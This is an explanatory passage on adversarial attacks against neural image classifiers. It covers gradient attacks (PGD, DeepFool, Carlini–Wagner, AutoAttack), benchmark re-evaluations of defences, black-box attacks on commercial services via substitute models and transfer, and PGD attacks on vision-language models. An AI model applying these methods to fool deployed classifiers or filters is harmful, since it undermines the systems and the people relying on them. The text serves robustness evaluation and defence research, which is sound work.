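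Madry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered closely, with no outliers. The maxima were far apart, so many different perturbations raised the loss to about the same level. The distances between maxima were close to those between random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them from the image were nearly perpendicular.

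From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima than PGD, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could exist. The experiment covered only a few images and one loss, cross-entropy, and the choice of loss later proved important.

They then attacked two networks they had trained on PGD examples, an MNIST digit classifier with ε = 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 image classifier with ε = 8/255.

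| Network | Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0 | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
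| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, six more gradients lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, and the next thirteen lowered it by another 4.2. On MNIST, going from 1 gradient to 40 lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and another 1,960 gradients lowered it by 3.9 more. The effect of each additional gradient shrinks quickly but doesn't reach zero. An evaluation with one 40-step run would have overstated the MNIST network's accuracy under attack by at least 3.9 points.

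Longer runs may do better partly because they can move each pixel farther. The 40-step attack used steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4. The allowed range for a pixel can be 0.6 wide, in which case a run that starts near one end can't reach the other.

These networks were trained to resist attack. On undefended networks, a single step often causes most of the errors that a longer attack would. The same MNIST architecture, trained only on clean images, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under the one-step attack FGSM.

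### The smallest change: L-BFGS and DeepFool

PGD addresses the budget problem. Other iterative attacks tackle the smallest-perturbation problem instead.

The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues would solve this problem exactly if the loss were convex, but neural network losses aren't, so it finds only an approximate solution. Goodfellow and colleagues thought the attack took too much computation to run inside a training loop.

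*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced an attack that finds a small perturbation with less computation by treating the network as if it were linear. For a linear classifier with two classes, an exact formula gives the nearest point on the boundary. The linear classifier used earlier to illustrate FGSM had the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and gave the input a score of 0.3. The length of the weight vector is √18 ≈ 4.24, so the boundary is 0.3/4.24 ≈ 0.071 away. The shortest change that reaches it is the weight vector times −0.3/18, or (−0.033, 0.017, −0.050, 0.033). The attacker has to go very slightly further to cross the boundary.

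With more than two classes, each wrong class ℓ has its own boundary with the original class. If f_ℓ is the score for class ℓ and f_y the score for the original class, the estimated distance to that boundary is

|f_ℓ(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_ℓ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂

DeepFool moves towards the class whose boundary it estimates is nearest, which isn't always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class A trails the original class by 2 points and the gap closes at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, while class B trails by 1 point and its gap closes at a rate of 2. Then A is 0.2 away and B is 0.5 away, so DeepFool moves towards A. Because a network isn't linear, the first move usually misses the boundary, so DeepFool recomputes the scores and gradients at the new point and moves again until the label changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formulas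 in full. Each move needs the gradient of every class's score, so a step takes far more computation with 1,000 classes than with ten.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes DeepFool's adversarial examples as closer to the original input than those from L-BFGS. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that DeepFool is a heuristic, so it isn't guaranteed to find the closest adversarial example.

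### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation. The defender trains one network with its class scores divided by a constant, then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95% of the time on ordinary networks but only 0.5% of the time on distilled ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

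Like L-BFGS, their ℓ2 attack turns the condition "the label must be t" into a second term of the objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

They tried seven versions of f. The best was based on the network's scores Z before their conversion into probabilities:

f(x′) = max(highest Z among the other classes − Z for class t, −κ)

The difference is positive while another class outscores t, and zero or negative otherwise. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing by going past the boundary. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, which produces a more confident error. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, the Carlini–Wagner formulation differs from L-BFGS only in using this margin loss instead of cross-entropy.

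The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. On the linear classifier above, moving a distance s in the best direction lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.3 − 4.24s, so the attacker minimises s² + c · max(0.3 − 4.24s, 0). With c = 0.02, the minimum is at s = 0.042, where the score is still 0.12 and the label hasn't changed. At c = 1/30, the minimum reaches the boundary at s = 0.071, and any larger c gives the same answer. On a network, however, a large c makes the first steps follow the direction that lowers f fastest, regardless of distance, and the search can end at a needlessly long perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore used binary search to find the smallest c that produces the target label. In their tests, 70% of the results were within 5% of the best that any c could give, and 98% were within 30%.

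The same problem explains why the choice of f matters. When a network is confident, the probability of the target class hardly changes near the original image and then rises steeply. For one loss based on probabilities, c had to average about a million to get the search started, which was far too large once it was under way. The scores, by contrast, change almost linearly between the original and the adversarial image, so one value of c works for the whole search.

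Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on 1,000 MNIST attacks with random target classes. Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, and their perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 4.35. Attacks using the margin loss on scores also always succeeded, with an average of 3.47. Those using a margin loss on probabilities averaged 3.22, but they succeeded only 44% of the time, and the average covers only the successful attacks.

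Carlini and Wagner kept pixel values valid with a change of variables. The attacker writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, and optimises w without clipping. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so they rounded the result and, where rounding spoiled the attack, repaired it by changing one pixel at a time. Rounding can undo very small perturbations, and some of their ImageNet attacks changed no pixel by more than one step on that scale.

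This accuracy takes a lot of computation. In the experiments that compared the losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, which makes 200,000 gradient evaluations for one image and one target class. They reported that the optimiser came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, so the other 9,000 steps usually improved the result only slightly.

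### AutoAttack

By 2020, many defences had passed a PGD test and then failed against a better one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blamed two features of ordinary PGD, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. They replaced both and combined the result with two other attacks in a package called AutoAttack, which has no settings to adjust.

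The new version of PGD, Auto-PGD or APGD, starts with a very large step of 2ε and reduces it as the search goes on. Each update also keeps part of the previous one, a technique called momentum. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves its step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since.

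After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The early intervals are long so that large steps can explore the allowed region, and the later ones are short so that the search can converge. The intervals lengthen in proportion to the total number of steps. The second condition would detect the loop in the two-coordinate example, where the best loss stops improving after the first step.

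The loss needed replacing because cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a network gives the three scores 5, 4 and 1, with the true class first. Multiplying all three by 1,000 changes no label, but the probability of the true class then differs from 1 by less than a computer can represent. The cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. Distillation exploits the same weakness, since a network that trains with its scores divided by T learns to produce larger ones. The Carlini–Wagner margin avoids the zero gradient but still depends on scale. Croce and Hein divide the margin by another difference between scores, which gives the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

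DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 5, 4 and 1, the formula gives −(5 − 4)/(5 − 1) = −0.25, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the result. The result is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. The formula needs at least three classes, and the targeted version needs four, so neither works on a two-class task such as spam filtering.

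Croce and Hein compared the two changes on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows the average robust accuracy for the best fixed-step version of PGD and for APGD with the same number of steps. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | PGD, best fixed step | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini–Wagner margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

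The adaptive step size lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, while switching from cross-entropy to the margin or DLR loss lowered it by more than 4 points. The DLR loss was only slightly better than the margin loss on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack has four members:

- **APGD with cross-entropy:** one run of 100 steps.
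- **APGD with the targeted DLR loss:** 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB:** an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation by approximating the boundary as linear, much like DeepFool, with 100 steps for each of the same number of target classes.
- **Square Attack:** a score-based attack with 5,000 queries.

An input counts as broken if any attack in the ensemble succeeds. On an input that withstands every attack, the two APGD attacks together use 1,000 gradient evaluations, and FAB adds 900 steps.

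### Published defences tested again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that the defence's designers had obtained using PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which is 36,000 gradient evaluations per image.

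Five of the CIFAR-10 models show why one attack isn't enough. One, by Carmon and colleagues (2019), adds extra data to adversarial training. Three use separate defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The fifth is the PGD-trained model by Madry and colleagues. The budget was 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent.

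| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Madry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
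| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the first two models, the gradient attacks agree to within about two points, and the published figures were only about three points too high. These results fit the conjecture that PGD is close to the best gradient attack fairly well, but the results on the other three models contradict it. APGD with cross-entropy barely reduced the accuracy of the model by Pang and colleagues, while the same algorithm with a different loss made it misclassify every image. Croce and Hein traced the problem with the model by Atzmon and colleagues to the scale of its scores. Almost all of its cross-entropy gradients were zero, and dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD effective.

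On the model by Xiao and colleagues, FAB failed on every image, and an attack without access to gradients beat every attack that had access, which is a sign of gradient masking. Combining the attacks lowered accuracy further than the best single attack did, because different attacks succeeded on different images.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. They didn't claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

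### Adapting the attack to the defence

An attack package with fixed settings won't suit every defence. On this point Croce and Hein cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who broke published defences by adapting their attacks to them. An attacker with full access knows how the defence works and can change the loss, the gradient or the search to suit it. An evaluation without such changes tests the model against an attacker who has the weights but doesn't use that knowledge of the defence.

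Randomised classifiers add noise or pick among several networks each time they run, so two gradients at the same point can differ. Suppose the average slope in one coordinate is 0.1, and single measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. One measurement then has the right sign only 58% of the time, while the average of 20 measurements has the right sign 81% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues called this kind of averaging expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they attacked randomised defences, so each step took 20 times as much computation. They also dropped FAB, because it stops at the boundary, where a small random variation in the classifier restores the correct label. Two CIFAR-10 models by Yang and colleagues (2019) had published accuracies of 52.8% and 40.8%, which the adapted attack reduced to 26.3% and 18.2%.

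Defences that process the image before classifying it require a different change to the attack. For instance, rounding pixel values to a few levels has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagating through it gives a zero gradient. The attacker can apply the rounding when computing the output and leave it out when computing the gradient. This gradient is approximate, but it usually points in a useful direction because rounding changes the image very little.

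Adapting an attack makes the effort behind it harder to compare with that of other attacks, because a count of gradient evaluations doesn't include the time a person spends working out why the standard attack failed.

### Comparing attacks with an equal allowance

Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but their experiments differ in models, settings and computation. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under one protocol. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. To compare attacks that need a fixed budget, such as FGSM and PGD, with attacks that minimise the perturbation directly, the researchers searched for the smallest ε at which each fixed-budget attack succeeds. The passes used in this search count towards the limit.

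An attack's optimality score compares its perturbations with the smallest that any tested attack found for the same images. Let ε₀ be the smallest budget at which the tested attacks together break every image. Each correctly classified image contributes ε₀ minus the size of the perturbation found, or zero if that is negative. The score is the attack's total divided by the total for the smallest known perturbations. For example, if the smallest known perturbations for three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, then ε₀ = 1.0 and the best possible total is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.3. An attack that finds perturbations of 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 has a total of 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1 and scores 85%. The final score is an average over several models.

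The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over one undefended model and four defended ones.

| Norm | Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | APGD | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ∞ | Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 999 | 989 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 62.9% | 40 | 20 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool | 46.8% | 129 | 128 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9% | 998 | 998 |
| ℓ2 | APGD | 92.9% | 775 | 755 |
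| ℓ2 | DeepFool | 40.6% | 256 | 255 |
| ℓ2 | One normalised gradient step | 37.9% | 41 | 20 |

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) adjusts the length of the perturbation separately from its direction. The biggest difference in the table is between one-step and multi-step attacks. Even with 20 tries at different budgets, the one-step attacks needed much larger perturbations. Among the ℓ∞ attacks, the 2016 method with a fixed step came within 3 points of APGD. DeepFool is fast but does poorly, probably because it stops at the first point beyond the decision boundary and uses only a fraction of the allowed perturbation.

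The ranking's limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Its usual settings, with several runs of 10,000 steps, exceed that limit, so the researchers had to cut the search down. In the ℓ∞ norm, the shortened attack scored 62.5% and sometimes found no adversarial example at any budget. Some of the researchers had also helped develop DDN and another top-ranked attack. However, their code is public, and the best attacks in their ranking include several by other researchers.

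Scores varied as much between implementations of the same attack as between different attacks. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version and about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox version used five random starts by default where the original used one, and it used up its allowed computation before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and the version in the AdvLib library scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default and AdvLib used the DLR loss. A defence can therefore look robust because the evaluator chose the wrong library. The researchers also found bugs, including a version of DeepFool that crashed on certain labels.

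No attack reached 100%, so even the best single method missed smaller perturbations that another method found.

### RobustBench and large vision models

AttackBench ranks attacks, whereas RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a standardised benchmark of defences. Cinà and colleagues took several of their models from RobustBench's collection, but they criticise it for measuring each model at a single, arbitrary budget, which doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls at larger budgets. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

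PGD also works on models that answer questions about images, since the attacker needs only the gradient of some loss with respect to the pixels. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) applies untargeted PGD to the image inputs of two models with public weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. It measures their accuracy on a subset of VQA v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. The attack made both models less accurate. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate than LLaVA on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, especially at larger perturbation budgets.

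Fox and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on clean images doesn't necessarily mean greater robustness, and that architecture and training may account for the difference. Two models are too few to separate those causes. The model with lower clean accuracy also had fewer correct answers to lose, so comparing the drops in accuracy makes it look better than comparing accuracy under attack might. PGD alone can overstate robustness, as the AutoAttack results showed, so the smaller drop could have occurred because that model's loss was harder for PGD to increase.

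## Attacks built on a substitute model

Companies that sell access to a classifier usually keep its weights secret, so an attacker may have to compute perturbations on a substitute model. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that when one model misclassifies an altered input, other models trained for the same task on similar data often misclassify it too. Szegedy and colleagues observed this on MNIST in 2013, even between networks trained on separate parts of the data.

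The attacker may get no feedback from the target, which *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls the "one-shot" setting. Alternatively, the attacker may query the target beforehand to build a better substitute.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed an attacker who sees only predicted labels and has no large training set. The attacker proceeds as follows:

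1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and choose a network architecture that suits the task.
2. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on all the inputs labelled so far.
4. Make a new input from each existing one: x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F_y(x)), where F_y is the substitute's output for the label y that the target gave to x.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
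6. Attack the substitute, for example with FGSM, and send the results to the target.

Step 4 moves each input in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that extra labels are most useful there, because the attacker wants to copy the target's decision boundaries and doesn't need high accuracy. When they queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

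Every round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 starting images become 800 after three rounds. To slow this growth, the attacker can extend only a fixed number of randomly chosen inputs in each round after the first few. With 400 new inputs per round from the fourth round on, ten rounds take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Reversing the sign of λ every few rounds also made the substitutes agree with their targets more often.

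Papernot and colleagues tested the method on commercial services that trained a model on a customer's data and then answered queries. They uploaded MNIST digits to one service, MetaMind, which trained a classifier that was 94.97% accurate and whose architecture they did not know. A substitute whose training started from 150 MNIST test images was only 81.20% accurate, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM images computed on the substitute with ε = 0.3. A second substitute, whose training started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, was 67.00% accurate, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial images computed on it.

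They repeated the attack on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or a logistic regression as the substitute. The table gives the targets' error rates in per cent, again with ε = 0.3.

| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
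| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

These rates are now of historical interest. The targets were simple digit classifiers with about 92% accuracy, and Amazon's was a logistic regression. The perturbation budget ε was nearly a third of the pixel range. The rates also cover all 10,000 test images, including those the targets would have misclassified without an attack. On 32×32 colour images of traffic signs, a locally trained target misclassified 64% to 69% of the altered images at the same ε.

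Papernot and colleagues describe the effect of the substitute's architecture as limited, but in one test with ε = 0.4 the target's error rate ranged from 43% to 76% depending on that architecture. The highest rate came from a substitute with the same architecture as the target, and removing all convolutional layers from the substitute caused the largest drop.

A substitute attack doesn't require the target to have gradients, so it also applies to decision trees and can get around gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.4. FGSM caused errors on 43% of images when it used the classifier's own gradients and on 71% when it used a substitute's. After training with ε = 0.3, the figures were 30% and 10%, so the substitute no longer gave the attacker an advantage.

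### Transfer between ImageNet models

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested whether adversarial examples made on one ImageNet classifier would fool another without any queries to it. They used three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. When they used an iterative attack to make untargeted examples on one network, another network misclassified 61% to 95% of them.

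Those perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, whereas a budget of ε = 8/255 allows at most 8. The same attack could fool the network it was computed on with a root-mean-square change below 2, but such small perturbations transferred poorly to other networks.

Targeted examples produced the chosen label on a second network at most 4% of the time, and larger perturbations didn't help. To see why, Liu and colleagues mapped each network's labels across a plane through one photograph, with VGG-16's gradient as one axis and a random direction as the other. The region with the correct label had nearly the same outline in all five networks, so a perturbation that moved the image out of it in one network usually did so in the others, which is all an untargeted attack needs. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels, so a perturbation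 that produced the chosen label in one network rarely produced it in another.

The map also suggests why one-step targeted attacks often fail even on the network whose gradient they use. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane, and a single step can reach only the labels along one line.

### Attacking several substitutes at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that several models misclassify is more likely to make an unseen model err as well. Their targeted attack therefore maximises the chosen label's average probability across k substitutes:

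maximise log(w₁p₁(x′) + w₂p₂(x′) + … + w_k p_k(x′))

Here pᵢ(x′) is the probability that substitute i gives to the chosen label, and the weights sum to 1. The objective can also include a penalty on distance. They attacked four of the five networks together and tested the images on the fifth. The table compares this joint attack with the best of the four networks used alone.

| Target | Chosen label, best single substitute | Chosen label, four substitutes | Any wrong label, best single substitute | Any wrong label, four substitutes |
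|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4% | 38% | 81% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% | 87% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 3% | 46% | 83% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% | 81% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% | 95% | 95% |

The untargeted ensemble attack did better even though its perturbations were smaller, with a root-mean-square change of about 17. The targeted ensemble attack's was about 30, compared with 23 for the single-substitute attack. Two of the substitutes were also closely related to the ResNet targets, which probably explains part of those targets' higher targeted rates.

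Liu and colleagues then sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They didn't know its model, training data or set of labels. Clarifai gave unrelated labels to 57% of the targeted examples computed on VGG-16 and to 76% of those computed on four networks. Its labels were close to the intended target for 2% of the first group and 18% of the second. The researchers judged these matches by eye, since Clarifai doesn't use ImageNet's labels.

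### One step, many steps and momentum

Kurakin and colleagues had found that iterative attacks, although stronger against the model whose gradients they use, transfer less well than one-step attacks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe this as a form of overfitting. A single step is too crude to exploit the substitute fully, while repeated steps can end at a local maximum that exists only in the substitute. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, adds up normalised gradients from all the steps so far:

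gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep, and with μ = 0 the method is the basic iterative method again.

The two-coordinate loss from the previous section, L = 0.2a + 0.1b − ab, shows the effect. With steps of 0.25, the plain attack alternated forever between (0, 0) and (0.25, 0.25). The slopes at (0, 0) are 0.2 and 0.1, which normalise to 0.67 and 0.33. At (0.25, 0.25) they are −0.05 and −0.15, which normalise to −0.25 and −0.75. Adding the normalised slopes with μ = 1 gives 0.42 and −0.42, so the second step increases a and decreases b. The attack reaches (1, −0.5) on its fourth step, where L = 0.65 and the label has flipped.

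Dong and colleagues computed attacks on Inception v3 and tested them on three other undefended networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, computed the same three attacks on a ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other undefended networks. They set ε = 16/255 and ran the iterative attacks for ten steps. The table shows average success rates in per cent.

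| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Three other networks | ResNet-50 itself | Seven other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 26.6 | 49.2 | 28.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 100.0 | 19.6 | 99.6 | 19.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 44.1 | 99.9 | 34.3 |

Adversarial examples made by plain iteration transfer worse than those made in a single step, and those made by iteration with momentum transfer best. This order held in results obtained nine years apart on different networks.

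Liu and colleagues found that, at equal perturbation size, their iterative attack caused errors on other networks 80% of the time on average, and a one-step attack 82% of the time. Two features of their iterative attack could explain the apparent disagreement with the earlier results. It used Adam, an optimiser with built-in momentum, and its perturbations were large enough to go well past the substitute's boundary, both of which should help an iterative attack to transfer. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether the final direction depends on peculiarities of one model. For targeted attacks there is little to compare, since one step rarely produces the chosen label even on the substitute.

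### Shared adversarial directions

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many adversarial directions two models have in common. They looked for perpendicular perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length that each raise the loss by at least a set amount. If the loss is roughly linear, each perturbation must then have a cosine of at least some α with the gradient. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so the number of such directions in d dimensions is at most

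k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d)

and this maximum is attainable. The brackets mean rounding down. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough to cause an error, for instance, there are 25 such directions.

Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, using one as a substitute for the other. With perturbations of length 5, they found an average of 44.28 adversarial directions per image in the substitute, of which 24.87 also worked on the target. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to the same length, fooled the substitute in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. The often-quoted figure of a 25-dimensional shared space comes from this experiment.

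The figure doesn't hold for networks in general. Between two convolutional networks on the same digits, an average of 15.18 adversarial directions were found in the substitute, and only 2.24 of them transferred. A perturbation of length 5 is also large for MNIST, at about 0.18 per pixel.

The calculation implies that a direction can be nearly perpendicular to a model's gradient and still be adversarial for that model, if the perturbation is long enough. Among 44 perpendicular adversarial directions, at least one must have a cosine of 0.15 or less with the gradient, an angle of at least 81°. This helps explain why attacks transferred between the five ImageNet networks that Liu and colleagues tested, even though the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to each other.

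Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the models' boundaries. In the adversarial direction, an undefended MNIST network's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average and 0.32 from a second network's boundary. The distance between the two boundaries was 0.63 when the second network was adversarially trained. An attacker who goes a little past the substitute's boundary will usually cross the target's too, which fits the poor transfer of the smallest perturbations.

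Part of the overlap comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s by an ℓ2 length of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any model. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional one. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) lists a related explanation from Ilyas and colleagues (2019), that models for the same task rely on the same "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Similar weights are a less likely cause, since *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) cites evidence that different ImageNet models have dissimilar weights.

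Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues added two coloured pixels to the images of 3s and 7s, with opposite signs on every 3 and equal signs on every 7. A quadratic model can classify perfectly using this pattern, but a linear model can't use it. Small perturbations fooled each model, but those that fooled one didn't work on the other. The dataset is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real one behaves this way.

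### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Hundreds of papers have since proposed ways to improve transfer, often without comparing them with the best earlier ones. Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style images under the same settings. Their targets include seven undefended networks and five defences, including adversarial training and methods that try to remove the perturbation before the image is classified. The table shows average success rates for some of the untargeted attacks, with all perturbations computed on a ResNet-50.

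| Attack | What it adds | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding before each gradient | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from nearby points | 54.6% | 40.8% |
| MEF | A search for flat regions of the loss | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| DRA | Fine-tuning of the substitute | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| OPS | Random transformations and random perturbations | 96.5% | 82.0% |

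Most of these additions make the gradient depend less on one exact image or set of weights, which fits the overfitting explanation. Several newer methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, which Wang and colleagues attribute to unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

Ensembles of substitutes still help. MI-FGSM using the ResNet-50 alone succeeded 23% of the time against four vision transformers, which are built very differently from a ResNet. A basic ensemble attack using four convolutional networks succeeded 54% of the time. The best attacks using a single substitute now beat that ensemble attack, and OPS reached 95% against the same transformers.

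Targeted transfer has improved since 2016, when attacks using a single substitute succeeded at most 4% of the time. The L2T attack, which learns a combination of image transformations, produced the chosen label on 78% of images on average across the seven undefended networks. It was designed for untargeted attacks, but it beat the methods designed for targeted ones. Against four of the five defences, L2T succeeded less than 3% of the time. OPS was more successful on defended models (36% to 70%) than on undefended ones (13% to 34%).

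The budget of 16/255 is twice the usual one for white-box tests, and the success rate counts every wrong label, including errors that a model would make without an attack. On the adversarially trained model, FGSM, the basic iterative method and MI-FGSM all scored between 39.7% and 40.6%, which suggests that the model would have made most of these errors anyway. The set of target models is also small. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tests nine transfer attacks on a much larger set of 98 undefended and 92 defended models, minus nine that didn't work with every attack.

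### What the attacker pays

An attacker who downloads a public model needs no queries and no training. One who trains a substitute on the target's answers makes the queries once and can then attack any number of inputs. In the Amazon test, 800 queries were used to produce 10,000 altered images, or 0.08 queries per image. Papernot and colleagues used only labels, so Dong and colleagues are mistaken in objecting that this approach needs full confidence scores. Their other objection, that it needs an impractical number of queries on a dataset as large as ImageNet, is plausible because Papernot and colleagues tested only digits and traffic signs.

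These attacks compute gradients on the substitute model instead of querying the target. FGSM takes one gradient per image, and MI-FGSM usually takes ten. The ensemble attack by Liu and colleagues takes 400, because it runs for 100 steps and computes a gradient on each of four networks at every step. Wang and colleagues ran their targeted attacks for 300 steps. Many recent methods also average gradients over several altered copies of the image at every step, and Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report the extra computation.

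A white-box attacker can check that each image works before using it, but an attacker who relies on transfer can only estimate the chance of success, for example by leaving one model out of the ensemble and testing the images on it. The estimate depends heavily on how closely that model resembles the target. MI-FGSM images from the ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 58% of the time and a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. Rounding can also affect the result, so Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial images as ordinary image files before measuring transfer.

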